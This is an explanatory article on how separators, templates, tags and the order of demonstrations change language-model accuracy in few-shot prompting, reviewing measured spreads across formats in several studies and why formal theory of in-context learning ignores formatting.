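# Prompt Formatting in In-Context Learning: What Separators and Layout Change, and Why Theory Leaves Them Out

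## What is in-context learning, and what counts as the format of a prompt?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. The prompt is the text a user gives the model, and the weights are the numbers in the network that are set by training. For example, to sort film reviews into positive and negative, a person can write out three reviews with their labels, add a fourth without one, and take the model's continuation as the answer. The older method, fine-tuning, trains the model further, typically on thousands of labelled reviews or more.

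Such a prompt needs separators between each review and its verdict, and between one example and the next, such as a colon, an arrow, a tab or a blank line. These separators carry no information about film reviews, but changing them can change a model's accuracy by tens of percentage points. Most of the mathematical theory of in-context learning omits them.

### From tokens to in-context learning

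A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these pieces before the model runs. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a comma, or the newline character that ends a line. Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a guide for developers who use Gemini models, gives the size of a token as about four characters.

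Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities make up the output distribution. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights on a huge body of text so that the actual next token gets a high probability. To generate text, software picks a token from the output distribution, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. At a setting called temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token.

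This procedure has no explicit notion of tasks, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed how well it can handle them. Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters (another word for weights), and they specified each task only in the text of the prompt. They called a worked example a demonstration. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, a one-shot prompt has one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt has as many as fit, usually 10 to 100 in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

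Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from pretraining. Recognition alone can't explain how models do some tasks. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave models with three to four billion parameters a list of sentences, with pleasant scenes labelled "foo" and bad ones labelled "bar". The models then labelled new sentences the same way, though they could only have learned which label went with which kind of scene from the prompt.

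### One task in two formats

Here is the film-review task with three demonstrations. The last review is the query, the input whose label the model must supply. Call this version format A:

```
Review: a quiet, lovely film
Sentiment: positive

Review: two hours I want back
Sentiment: negative

Review: the cast is superb
Sentiment: positive

Review: a dull, noisy mess
Sentiment:
```

And this is format B:

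```
a quiet, lovely film -> positive
two hours I want back -> negative
the cast is superb -> positive
a dull, noisy mess ->
```

Both versions contain the same reviews and labels in the same order. The table shows the first demonstration and the query divided into tokens, with `\n` for a newline and `␣` for a space. Real tokenizers differ in the details (some would split "Sentiment" in two), but this division is typical.

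| Part of the prompt | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Field name before the input | `Review` `:` | none |
| Input | `␣a` `␣quiet` `,` `␣lovely` `␣film` | `a` `␣quiet` `,` `␣lovely` `␣film` |
| Label separator | `\n` `Sentiment` `:` | `␣->` |
| Label | `␣positive` | `␣positive` |
| Example separator | `\n\n` | `\n` |
| Field name before the query | `Review` `:` | none |
| Query | `␣a` `␣dull` `,` `␣noisy` `␣mess` | `a` `␣dull` `,` `␣noisy` `␣mess` |
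| Label separator, end of prompt | `\n` `Sentiment` `:` | `␣->` |

The label separator is what comes between an input and its label, and the example separator is what comes between demonstrations. In format A, the label separator contains a field name, "Sentiment". The template is the fixed text into which inputs and labels go, including field names, separators, spacing and capitalisation. The layout is the order, number and position of the demonstrations. From here on, "format" means the template and layout together. Formats A and B differ only in template.

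Split this way, the first demonstration takes twelve tokens in format A and eight in format B, and six of them are content in both formats. Half of the demonstration in format A is therefore template. The first word of the review also usually becomes a different token in each format, even though it looks the same to a human reader. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so they encode "a" at the start of a line differently from "a" after a colon and a space.

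Write $x_i$ for an input, $y_i$ for its label, $s_L$ for the label separator and $s_E$ for the example separator. A prompt with $k$ demonstrations is then the string

$$x_1\, s_L\, y_1\, s_E\; x_2\, s_L\, y_2\, s_E\; \cdots\; x_k\, s_L\, y_k\, s_E\; x_{k+1}\, s_L$$

and the model's continuation is its answer for the query $x_{k+1}$. A field name in front of the input, such as "Review:", can count as the tail of $s_E$, with one extra copy at the very start. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, use a tab for $s_L$ and a newline for $s_E$.

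Format and content are sometimes hard to separate. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. GPT-3 scored 76.2% on the plain passages, and part of the difficulty is that nothing in a plain passage shows that exactly one word should follow. Brown and colleagues rewrote the test as sentences with a blank, followed by an arrow and the missing word. Although the arrow gives no information about the missing word, the blank gives some about the task. In this format, GPT-3 scored 86.4% with few-shot prompts but 72.5% with a single demonstration, which is below its plain-passage score. The smallest model in the family lost almost 20 points from the few-shot format. The number of demonstrations changed along with the format, so we can't tell from these scores how much each contributed.

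### A separator is an ordinary token

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, has no separate channel for marking boundaries. The arrow in format B has an entry in the vocabulary just as "film" does, and it passes through the same layers. The probability of a string of tokens $t_1 \dots t_n$ makes its role plain:

$$p(t_1 \dots t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$$

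The first arrow is the predicted token in one factor of this product, the probability the model gives to an arrow after "a quiet, lovely film". That probability is probably low, because few reviews on the web continue with an arrow. Every later factor, including the one for the answer to the query, is conditioned on the arrow, so the separator also affects the probability of everything after it.

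In a few-shot prompt, the user puts a separator, such as a newline, after each label, no matter how improbable it is at that point. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) identifies this as one formal reason why a few-shot prompt differs from the text the model was trained on.

Chat models add another layer of formatting. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for users of its Transformers software, explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. A chat template converts a list of messages into that sequence, and for most models it inserts special tokens that mark where a message begins or ends and who wrote it. Users normally don't see these tokens. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same pretrained base model, but their chat templates use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes performance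 drastically worse. Many templates also end with a marker that opens the model's own turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

A few-shot prompt can therefore take two forms in a chat. One puts all the demonstrations inside a single message, separated by newlines or tags, and the special tokens surround the whole message. The other makes each input a user message and each label a reply, so the special tokens serve as $s_L$ and $s_E$.

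### Two ways of reading an answer

A model outputs a probability distribution over tokens. There are two common ways to turn that distribution into an answer that can be scored as right or wrong on a benchmark.

In the first, the evaluator fixes the possible answers in advance and compares their probabilities. For the film reviews that means looking up "positive" and "negative" in the output distribution after the last label separator and taking the larger, even if both are small. Answers longer than one token need some correction, because every extra token multiplies in another factor below one. Brown and colleagues mostly compared the probability per token. On three datasets they instead divided by the probability that the same answer has after a generic cue:

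$$\frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{"Answer: "})}$$

This favours answers that the prompt has made more probable over answers that are common anyway. The cue is part of the template, so the scoring rule also depends on a choice of format. Gao and Gao keep more of the information by reporting the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 2 means the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the wrong one.

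In the second way, the model writes freely, and a program searches the text for an answer and checks it. The two methods can give different answers from the same output distribution. Suppose that after the query the model gives probabilities of 0.40 to a newline, 0.30 to "negative" and 0.10 to "positive" (the numbers are invented). Comparing the options yields "negative". Generation at temperature zero begins with a newline, and the result then depends on what the model writes next and which answer formats the program accepts. Generation also needs a stopping rule, because a base model that has just completed the fourth review will often go on to write a fifth. The usual remedy is to cut the output at a chosen string, and the example separator is a natural choice.

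Evaluators cannot always choose between the two. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, part of the documentation of a widely used open-source evaluation program from the research group EleutherAI, evaluators can compare probabilities only through interfaces that accept a raw string, not those that accept only a list of messages. A compromise has been to write the first words of the model's reply, such as "Sentiment:", and let the model finish the line, but Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that the company's models no longer accept this from the Claude 4.6 generation onward.

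### What people put between examples

Brown and colleagues separated GPT-3's demonstrations with one or two newlines, depending on the task. The *Task Configuration Reference* for EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness lists two newlines as the default string between demonstrations and a single space as the default between input and label. Wies and colleagues note the program's double newline, though their own formula uses one. Listing only a space between input and label is a little misleading, because a cue such as "Answer:" usually comes right before the space and the software counts that cue as part of the input. Here, the label separator includes both the cue and the space.

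The program also lets an evaluator format one dataset with several ready-made templates. lm-evaluation-harness' *Prompt Formats* shows a question about the capital of France with four cities listed under the letters A to D, where the label is "C", and again without the list, where the label is "Paris". Both versions compare the probabilities of the possible answers. In two other templates, the model writes out its answer, in one case after reasoning step by step. For chat models, the default label separator changes from a space to nothing, and demonstrations become alternating messages unless the evaluator switches that off. HELM, an evaluation suite from Stanford University, has its own templates, including one with the field names "Passage", "Question" and "Answer". A benchmark score is therefore obtained with a specific format, often one that nobody chose for the model being tested.

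AI companies recommend XML-style tags, which mark where a piece of text begins and ends. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* has an example much like the film reviews: three product reviews, each in a numbered `<product_review>` tag and followed by its label in an `<assistant_response>` tag with the same number. Anthropic recommends putting each demonstration in an `<example>` tag and all of them in an `<examples>` tag, so that the model can tell demonstrations from instructions. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* wraps a demonstration in a tag, with the field names "INPUT" and "OUTPUT" inside it. Google's Gemini guide also has few-shot prompts in the older style, with "Question:" and "Answer:" and a blank line in between. It emphasizes keeping the format consistent across examples, including "XML tags, white spaces, newlines, and example splitters".

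Tags mark the end of a demonstration more clearly than newlines do. If a review runs to several paragraphs, a blank line inside it looks exactly like the blank line that ends the demonstration. It is less clear whether any particular tag is better than another. Anthropic's earlier guide, *Use XML tags*, said there were no "canonical 'best' XML tags" from Claude's training, and the companies give no accuracy figures for the tag names they chose.

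The theory includes very little of this formatting. Wang and colleagues, whose work is experimental, write their prompt both as a list of pairs $((x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n), x_{n+1})$ and as the string with its tabs and newlines. Most theorems about in-context learning start from the list, where the pairs are already separated and the labels identified. Wies and colleagues go further than most by including the newline in their mathematics, along with an assumption about how the text before it relates to the text after it, but their formula puts the label directly after the input with no separator. The model receives the string, so it has to work out from the tokens where each demonstration begins and ends and which part of it is the label, a problem called segmentation. A theorem about the list makes the same prediction for formats A and B, though a real model may answer them differently.

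## How much can accuracy change when only the format changes?

In the first large measurement, accuracy differed between the best and worst few-shot prompt formats by 7.5 points on the median task and by more than 70 points on a few tasks. Later papers tend to cite the larger number, which is correct but applies only to those few tasks.

This gap is the spread. If a model's accuracy under format $p_i$ is $m(p_i)$, then over $n$ formats

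$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i) - \min_i m(p_i)$$

Testing another format can widen the spread between the highest and lowest accuracy but never narrow it, so a longer list of formats can make a model look more fragile. Even the spread on a median task is a worst case over the formats the researchers tested.

### A grammar of equivalent formats

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wanted a list of formats that an ordinary user might plausibly write and that all mean the same thing. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates templates. Its basic unit is a field, such as "Passage: " followed by a slot for text:

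$$B_1(d, s, f) = f(d)\; s\; \langle\text{text}\rangle$$

Here $d$ is the descriptor ("Passage"), $s$ is the separator after it (a colon and a space) and $f$ sets the capitalisation. Another rule joins several fields with a string $c$, such as a newline or two vertical bars. A further rule builds lists of answer options and varies the numbering style (A, a, 1, I) and the brackets around the number. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors in the same order.

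Format A of the film-review task has the fields "Review" and "Sentiment". Under this grammar, format A is equivalent to `REVIEW:: <text> || SENTIMENT:: <text>` but not to format B, which has no field names. The grammar also excludes combinations that look unnatural, such as a newline after "Input:" when the rest of the example sits on one line. Sclar and colleagues kept the demonstrations, their order and the newlines between them fixed, so they tested label separators, capitals and option lists, but not the example separator.

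Testing every format on every question is expensive. With 320 formats and 1,000 questions, one task takes 320,000 answers. Their program, FormatSpread, treats the search like a gambler's choice among slot machines, where each format is a machine and its accuracy is the payout. For format $i$ the program keeps the number of questions asked, $N_i$, and the number answered correctly, $S_i$. In each round it draws a random guess at every format's accuracy,

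$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i + S_i,\; \beta_i + N_i - S_i)$$

where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ encode the starting guess. The draws vary widely for a format with few answers so far and settle down as answers come in. The program then tries the format with the highest draw on a fresh batch of questions and updates its counts. Half of the budget goes to finding the best format this way. The other half goes to finding the worst, using the lowest draw and starting from the counts already collected. With 51,200 answers for 320 formats, FormatSpread came within one point of the true spread. Dividing the questions evenly among the formats came within four.

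### The typical task and the extreme one

Sclar and colleagues ran these tests on 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with human-written instructions. The prompts had one or five demonstrations. The models were those of the time: Meta's LLaMA-2 in three sizes, two versions of Falcon-7B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. (The number in a model's name, as in 7B, is its parameter count in billions.)

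The median of 7.5 points comes from ten random formats per task. For the LLaMA-2 models, a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points. The paper became known for a gap of 76 points, the largest it reports for LLaMA-2-13B. A search over 320 formats with a single demonstration found a larger maximum of 87.6 points for LLaMA-2-70B, with a median of 17.1. A search of the same size found a maximum of 56.2 and a median of 6.4 for GPT-3.5, but it scored generated text because the interface did not provide full token probabilities.

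Some of any spread in accuracy between formats is sampling error. An accuracy measured on 1,000 questions has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. If the errors were independent, the best and worst of ten equally good formats would differ by about 5 points by chance alone. Chance contributes less than that because every format is tested on the same questions, which makes the errors correlated, but a spread of 3 or 4 points on a single task is still weak evidence that format matters.

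A user who picks one reasonable format will rarely land on the best or worst one, so the spread of all the scores is a better guide for them than the gap between the highest and lowest. Across 500 formats, the standard deviation of LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy was about 4 points on the median task, so two formats picked at random would typically differ by 4 or 5 points. This figure also includes some noise, because each format was tested on only 250 questions.

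Very small edits can change accuracy a lot. One of the 53 tasks asks which of four kinds of stereotype a passage concerns: gender, profession, race or religion. Accuracy was 4.3% with the field names written as `passage:` and `answer:`, and 82.6% without the colons. Uniform guessing would score 25%, so guessing alone can't explain the 4.3%, but a strong bias towards the wrong labels would. In the paper's list of results for generated answers, the format with colons did better, at 61.2% compared with 33.2% without them. Most edits had much smaller effects. When Sclar and colleagues changed one element at a time and compared the probabilities of the allowed answers, 11% of the edits moved accuracy by 5 points or more.

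They also looked for rules to predict which formats work, and found few. In 43% of the 31 tasks they analysed for this, at least two choices of separator after the field name gave clearly different accuracy, meaning that the middle halves of their score distributions did not overlap. The same was true of capitalisation choices in 3% of the tasks. So separators matter more than capitals, but the best separator varies from task to task.

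Small edits to a good format don't reliably lead to a better one. Sclar and colleagues took chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did in about 33% of cases, the rate expected if the three accuracies were in random order. Someone who makes small formatting tweaks and keeps whatever helps therefore gets almost no guidance from earlier tweaks about what to try next.

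### Thirty characters between examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the example separator, which Sclar and colleagues had held fixed. They tried 30 single characters (the newline and 29 punctuation marks and symbols) and kept everything else the same. They ran the tests with lm-evaluation-harness and put all the demonstrations and the question into one user message, as a person typing into a chat window might.

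The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), ARC-challenge (science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning). The table gives the spread in points, with the standard deviation over the 30 separators in brackets.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 (3.7) | 5.8 (1.2) | 29.1 (6.7) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0 (5.7) | 1.8 (0.4) | 5.1 (1.0) |
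| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 (6.0) | 10.5 (1.8) | 16.4 (2.9) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 (4.1) | 2.6 (0.6) | 40.0 (9.8) |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 (8.8) | not tested | not tested |

Su and colleagues report a 23.5-point spread in Qwen's MMLU scores, but their full list includes a lower score, 40.1% for the dollar sign, which makes the spread 25.0 points.

A large spread can come from one outlying separator or from variation across many. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma scored between 79.0% and 81.4% with 29 of the separators but 65.0% with the question mark, which accounts for most of its 16-point spread. On ARC-challenge, Gemma's 10.5-point spread comes mostly from the newline, which scored unusually well, while the other 29 separators scored within 2.6 points of each other. Llama-3.1-70B's scores on CommonsenseQA are scattered from 35% to 75%, and almost any change of separator shifts them noticeably.

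Two separators account for most of GPT-4o's 45.6-point range. The model scored 33.0% with the question mark and 48.9% with the colon, but between 61.0% and 78.6% with the other 28 separators. Because token probabilities were again unavailable, Su and colleagues had the model write out its answers. They extracted the letter with their own program after the standard one failed to read the answers correctly. GPT-4o's figure is therefore not directly comparable with the others.

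The question mark was the worst separator in six of the thirteen combinations of model and benchmark. This may be because an example separator comes straight after a label, so each answer in the demonstrations reads as though it were in doubt ("B?"). Nobody has shown that this is the cause, but it is a reason to be careful about treating separators as meaningless. A separator can have a meaning in ordinary text even though it carries no information about the question.

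For the two Llama models, the newline was the best or nearly the best separator on MMLU, so someone who already uses newlines would gain little by switching. Qwen scored 52.5% with the newline and 65.0% with an exclamation mark, so the conventional format understated its accuracy by more than 12 points. Su and colleagues recommend both separators based on results from the open models, but for GPT-4o both were below average, and the exclamation mark was the third worst of the 30 separators.

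The effect is larger when the demonstrations have to teach the model something. On MMLU, a model could ignore the demonstrations and still answer from what it knows. Banking77 is a set of bank customers' questions, each labeled with what the customer wants. Su and colleagues replaced the labels with meaningless names such as "class_00", so that only the demonstrations could show what each one meant. With two to ten demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy varied between about 20% and 80% depending on whether a space or a newline separated them. A space is an extreme choice because it also separates the words within the questions, so nothing marks where a demonstration ends.

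In a dictionary-lookup task, where the prompt lists keys with their values and the model must return the value for one key, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Su and colleagues tried to explain this by measuring how much each key contributed to the model's output. They used feature ablation, which removes a piece of the input and records how the output changes. The requested key's score was 25% higher with newlines than with spaces, a difference far beyond chance ($t = 15.59$).

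They call these numbers attention scores and conclude that a good separator steers attention to the right place. But ablation measures influence on the output, not the attention weights inside the network. An output that contains the right value will nearly always depend more on the right key, so the higher score could merely reflect the correct answers. The result fits the steering explanation, but it would also appear if newlines helped in some other way.

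### Naming the separator in the prompt

If the model has trouble finding the boundaries, naming the separator should help. Su and colleagues added a line before the demonstrations that told the model which character separated the questions. The table compares the average and spread of scores over the 30 separators, without and with this line. Both columns use the paper's full lists of scores because its summary table swaps the labels of the two MMLU rows.

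| Benchmark and model | Average accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8 → 42.7 | 18.3 → 17.5 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7 → 76.5 | 16.1 → 16.5 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 → 63.9 | 25.0 → 15.7 |
| ARC-challenge, Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 → 49.2 | 5.8 → 6.4 |
| ARC-challenge, Llama-3.1-70B | 68.7 → 70.2 | 2.6 → 1.7 |
| ARC-challenge, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 51.5 | 1.8 → 6.2 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9 → 57.8 | 29.1 → 46.4 |
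| CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-70B | 52.2 → 77.8 | 40.0 → 17.9 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7 → 83.1 | 5.1 → 2.1 |

The added line raises average accuracy in all nine rows, but the spread across separators grows in four of them, so Su and colleagues are only partly right to describe the result as greater robustness. On CommonsenseQA, for example, Llama-3.1-8B does much better with the added line, but its accuracy depends more on the choice of separator.

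Part of the Llama models' gain of 25 to 28 points on CommonsenseQA, the largest reported, may come from telling the model about the examples that follow. On CommonsenseQA and one other benchmark, Su and colleagues added a whole line that both introduces the examples and names the separator. On MMLU, the harness already opens the prompt with a line announcing multiple-choice questions, and they reworded it to name the separator. MMLU therefore gives the cleaner comparison, with gains of about 3 points for each Llama model and 14 for Qwen.

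Su and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on a public set of instructions and replies, replacing the newline in the chat template with randomly chosen characters, and compared it with the same model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. They report that random separators brought no consistent improvement, and suspect that this is because the training data contained no few-shot prompts. A simpler reason may be that there was little sensitivity left to remove, since the model's spread on MMLU was only 1.2 points after ordinary fine-tuning (and 2.2 after training with random separators). It is unclear why this small model is so much steadier than the larger ones, because the comparison doesn't include its scores from before fine-tuning.

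### Changing more than a character

Some formats differ by much more than a separator. In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) wrote whole prompts, including instructions and examples, in four formats: plain text, Markdown (headings and bullet points), and JSON and YAML, two notations programmers use for structured data. They tested two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4 on answering knowledge questions, extracting names from financial text, and writing and translating code.

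The largest gap is on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, where one version of GPT-4 scored 76.2% with plain text and 22.0% with JSON. This gap is an outlier, as the median gap between the best and worst of the four formats is just under 9 points across all 28 combinations of model and test. The median is about 11 points for each version of GPT-3.5 and 7 for each version of GPT-4. The overall median is about as large as the typical gap Sclar and colleagues found with ten formats, though they tested different models and tasks.

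He and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the same answer to the same question in two formats. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer in Markdown and JSON for only 16% of the questions, while both versions of GPT-4 did so for more than half. So many more answers can change than a 9-point difference in accuracy suggests, because answers that become right offset answers that become wrong.

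In chain-of-thought prompting, each demonstration includes the reasoning that leads to the answer, so a prompt may contain several dense paragraphs. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Can Separators Improve Chain-of-Thought Prompting?*, added a separator after each demonstration and called the method CoT-Sep. With three newlines as the separator, GPT-3.5 improved from 70.4% to 71.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 46.5% to 49.3% on AQuA, a set of algebra questions. The AQuA gain is seven questions out of 254. Three hash signs or three asterisks made less difference, and some other separators lowered the scores slightly.

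The position of the separator also mattered. When Park and colleagues put newlines between the sentences of each solution instead of between solutions, accuracy on AQuA fell from the original 46.5% to between 44.2% and 45.8%. This is consistent with separators helping by marking where a demonstration ends, although the differences again amount to only a few questions.

Their largest gain, 5.1 points for GPT-4-turbo on GSM8K, is doubtful. They limited answers to 128 tokens in that test, and GPT-4-turbo scored only 63.0% without the extra separators, compared with 89.4% for the older GPT-4. The most likely reason is that the limit cut off many of GPT-4-turbo's solutions before they reached an answer. The separators may have helped by making the solutions shorter. GPT-4 showed no reliable gain. Its score went from 89.4% to 88.6% with three newlines and to 89.6% with three hash signs.

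### Does the better model stay better?

The evidence suggests that format affects models differently, which can distort comparisons between them. Sclar and colleagues took pairs of formats in which one was worse for one model and measured how often it was also worse for another. The rate was 57% between LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, and 61% between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, where chance would give 50%. He and colleagues found that on MMLU, JSON was the best of four formats for both versions of GPT-3.5 and the worst for both versions of GPT-4. Two versions of GPT-3.5 largely shared their best formats, but a version of GPT-3.5 and one of GPT-4 had few in common.

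Changing the format can therefore reverse which of two models scores higher. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B and found that when one leads by at least 2 points under one format, there is a 14% chance that a different format puts the other ahead by at least 2 points. In about three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a researcher who had tested only one of the formats would have reported a firm conclusion. Similarly, He and colleagues cite *Mind Your Format* (Voronov and colleagues, 2024) as warning that evaluations with a fixed template can mislead.

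Su and colleagues write that changing the separator can put any model in the lead. Their scores support this only if each model can use a different separator. When the three small models use the same separator on MMLU, Qwen comes first with 25 of the 30 separators and Gemma with five, including the newline. Llama-3.1-8B never comes first. The choice of separator still determines whether Qwen or Gemma leads, and an evaluator who used the newline would have picked Gemma, which loses to Qwen with most other separators.

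Some model rankings hold when the format changes. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tests seven models that answer questions about images, varying the separators between answer options and the style of the option labels. On the benchmark MM-Bench, Qwen-2.5-VL came first in every format tested, by 0.1 to 3.8 points. Whether a format can overturn a ranking depends mainly on how close the models' scores already are.

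Rewording has a similar effect to reformatting. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026), Lee, Zhang and colleagues evaluated small language models mainly by how well they predict the next token of new text, partly because they consider tests such as MMLU too sensitive to formatting and scoring rules.

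### Models of 2025 and 2026

The models in the separator tests of Su and colleagues all date from 2024. Some more recent studies test newer models and others still test old ones, but most vary something other than the separator. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) compared five ways of asking for an answer, from a bare reply to strict JSON, on four models from 2024. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the spread was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Most of the 76-point spread, which is far larger than any in the earlier studies, comes from answers that the scoring program could not read.

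Two technical papers contain small tests of current open models. *dQwen3.5* (2026) introduces diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing strictly from left to right. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the paper replaces the benchmark's usual begin and end markers with a Markdown code block. Scores rose by 0.2 to 6.2 points for the models with up to 1.4 billion parameters in their main network and fell for the largest models. In the image benchmark, Gemma-3's score varied by 1.5 points, from 76.6% to 78.1%, across 16 ways of labelling the answer options.

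For the large commercial models, the reported effects on ordinary tasks are mostly small. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 loses about 2% on MMLU when the questions contain typing errors, which change the content rather than the format but give an idea of the scale. *Brittlebench* concludes that frontier models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller open ones, and that the differences are large enough to reorder a leaderboard. A 2% effect is enough to change the ranking when the top models are within a point or two of each other.

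*A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tests whether models can calculate how electricity flows through a network. No model came close to the accuracy of ordinary engineering software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was within 5% of the correct value in 37% to 38% of cases under all four prompt formats. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best format in a first set of 50 cases was no longer the best in a second set of 100. Each was run only once, so it is unclear whether harder cases or chance changed the order. Many claims about which format works best for a given model are based on samples of this size.

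*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tests the newest models of any study discussed here: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models. Eliav wrote thousands of invented facts as Markdown, plain text, prose or tables, put them into the prompt and asked about individual facts. The experiment varies the format of a reference text, not the separator between demonstrations, but it shows when formatting still affects the accuracy of such models. Up to about 64,000 tokens, format did not matter, and every model scored 98% to 100% in every format.

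Differences appeared as the prompts approached the limit of what a model could handle. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38% of the questions correctly from plain text and at least 82% from each of the other formats. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 instead did best with plain text, at 87%, and worst with Markdown and prose, at 67%. Each figure comes from 20 questions asked three times, so one question accounts for 5 percentage points. Three quarters of Sonnet 5's errors with Markdown at that length were refusals to answer on the grounds of insufficient information.

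In a second experiment, Eliav gave the models between 10 and 160 rules to follow while writing a short essay. The share of rules Sonnet 5 followed differed by at most 1.2 percentage points between Markdown and plain text. Gemini 3.5 Flash was about as steady with most lists of rules, but when 40 rules were written as continuous prose, the share it followed was 18 points lower than with plain text. Many of the affected replies contained only a fragment of what looked like the model's own check of the rules, with no essay.

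## Does the arrangement of the demonstrations matter too?

Yes, the arrangement matters too. In an early test, changing only the order of the same four film reviews moved a model's accuracy between about 50%, the level of guessing, and over 85%. In newer models, accuracy usually varies by a few points, though a new order still changes many individual answers. Whether the demonstrations come before or after the query also matters, as does whether each input has a label next to it.

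### Four reviews in 24 orders

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of order in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*. They took two positive and two negative reviews from SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and tried all 24 orders with a template close to format A. They tested GPT-2 in four sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 with 2.7 and 175 billion. They measured each accuracy on 256 sentences, so its standard error was at most about 3 points, far too small to explain a gap of 35 points.

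Accuracy varied less for larger models on some tasks. On SST-2, the standard deviation of accuracy was 10.7 points for the smaller GPT-3 and 0.6 for the larger one. But on Subj, where the model has to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, the standard deviation was still 7.3 points for the larger GPT-3. Adding demonstrations raised GPT-2's accuracy but did not remove the variation.

A good order for one model can be a bad one for another. With one order, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored 88.7% and the next size down scored 51.6%. Lu and colleagues also ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for each model and compared the rankings. The rank correlation between the two GPT-3 models was 0.05, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the larger GPT-3 scored almost the same with every order on SST-2. The standard deviation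 of its scores was equal to one or two sentences out of 256, so its ranking must be largely noise.

Most of the bad orders made the model give nearly every sentence the same label. (Correcting the probabilities for this bias raised accuracy, but the order still mattered.) Lu and colleagues used the symptom to pick good orders without any extra labelled data. They had the model continue the prompts to produce new, made-up inputs, and threw away the labels it wrote for them. Then they classified these inputs under every order and computed the entropy of the predicted labels:

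$$\text{GlobalE}_m = -\sum_{v} p_m^v \log p_m^v$$

Here $p_m^v$ is the share of made-up inputs that get label $v$ under order $m$. The entropy is zero if every input gets the same label, and highest if the labels are evenly spread. For the largest GPT-2 on SST-2, the four orders with the highest entropy averaged 81.8%, compared with 66.8% for all orders and 86.1% for the four orders that performed best. Across eleven tasks, the average relative gain was 13%. The method assumes that the labels should be roughly balanced, so it could pick a bad order for a task where one label is rare.

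### Order in newer models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, compared the effect of reordering the demonstrations with the effect of replacing them. They tested 15 models, most of them open models with up to 27 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. For each task they took ten sets of 8 to 28 demonstrations and put each set into ten orders. If $a_{i,j}$ is the accuracy with set $i$ in order $j$, then

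$$\text{order sensitivity} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \operatorname{std}(a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,10})$$

and selection sensitivity is the same calculation with the roles of $i$ and $j$ swapped. On average, order sensitivity was 1.97 points and selection sensitivity 2.25. So order matters almost as much as the choice of examples, but neither matters very much. The standard deviations for GPT-2 on SST-2 were around 10 points, although the tasks and the number of demonstrations were different.

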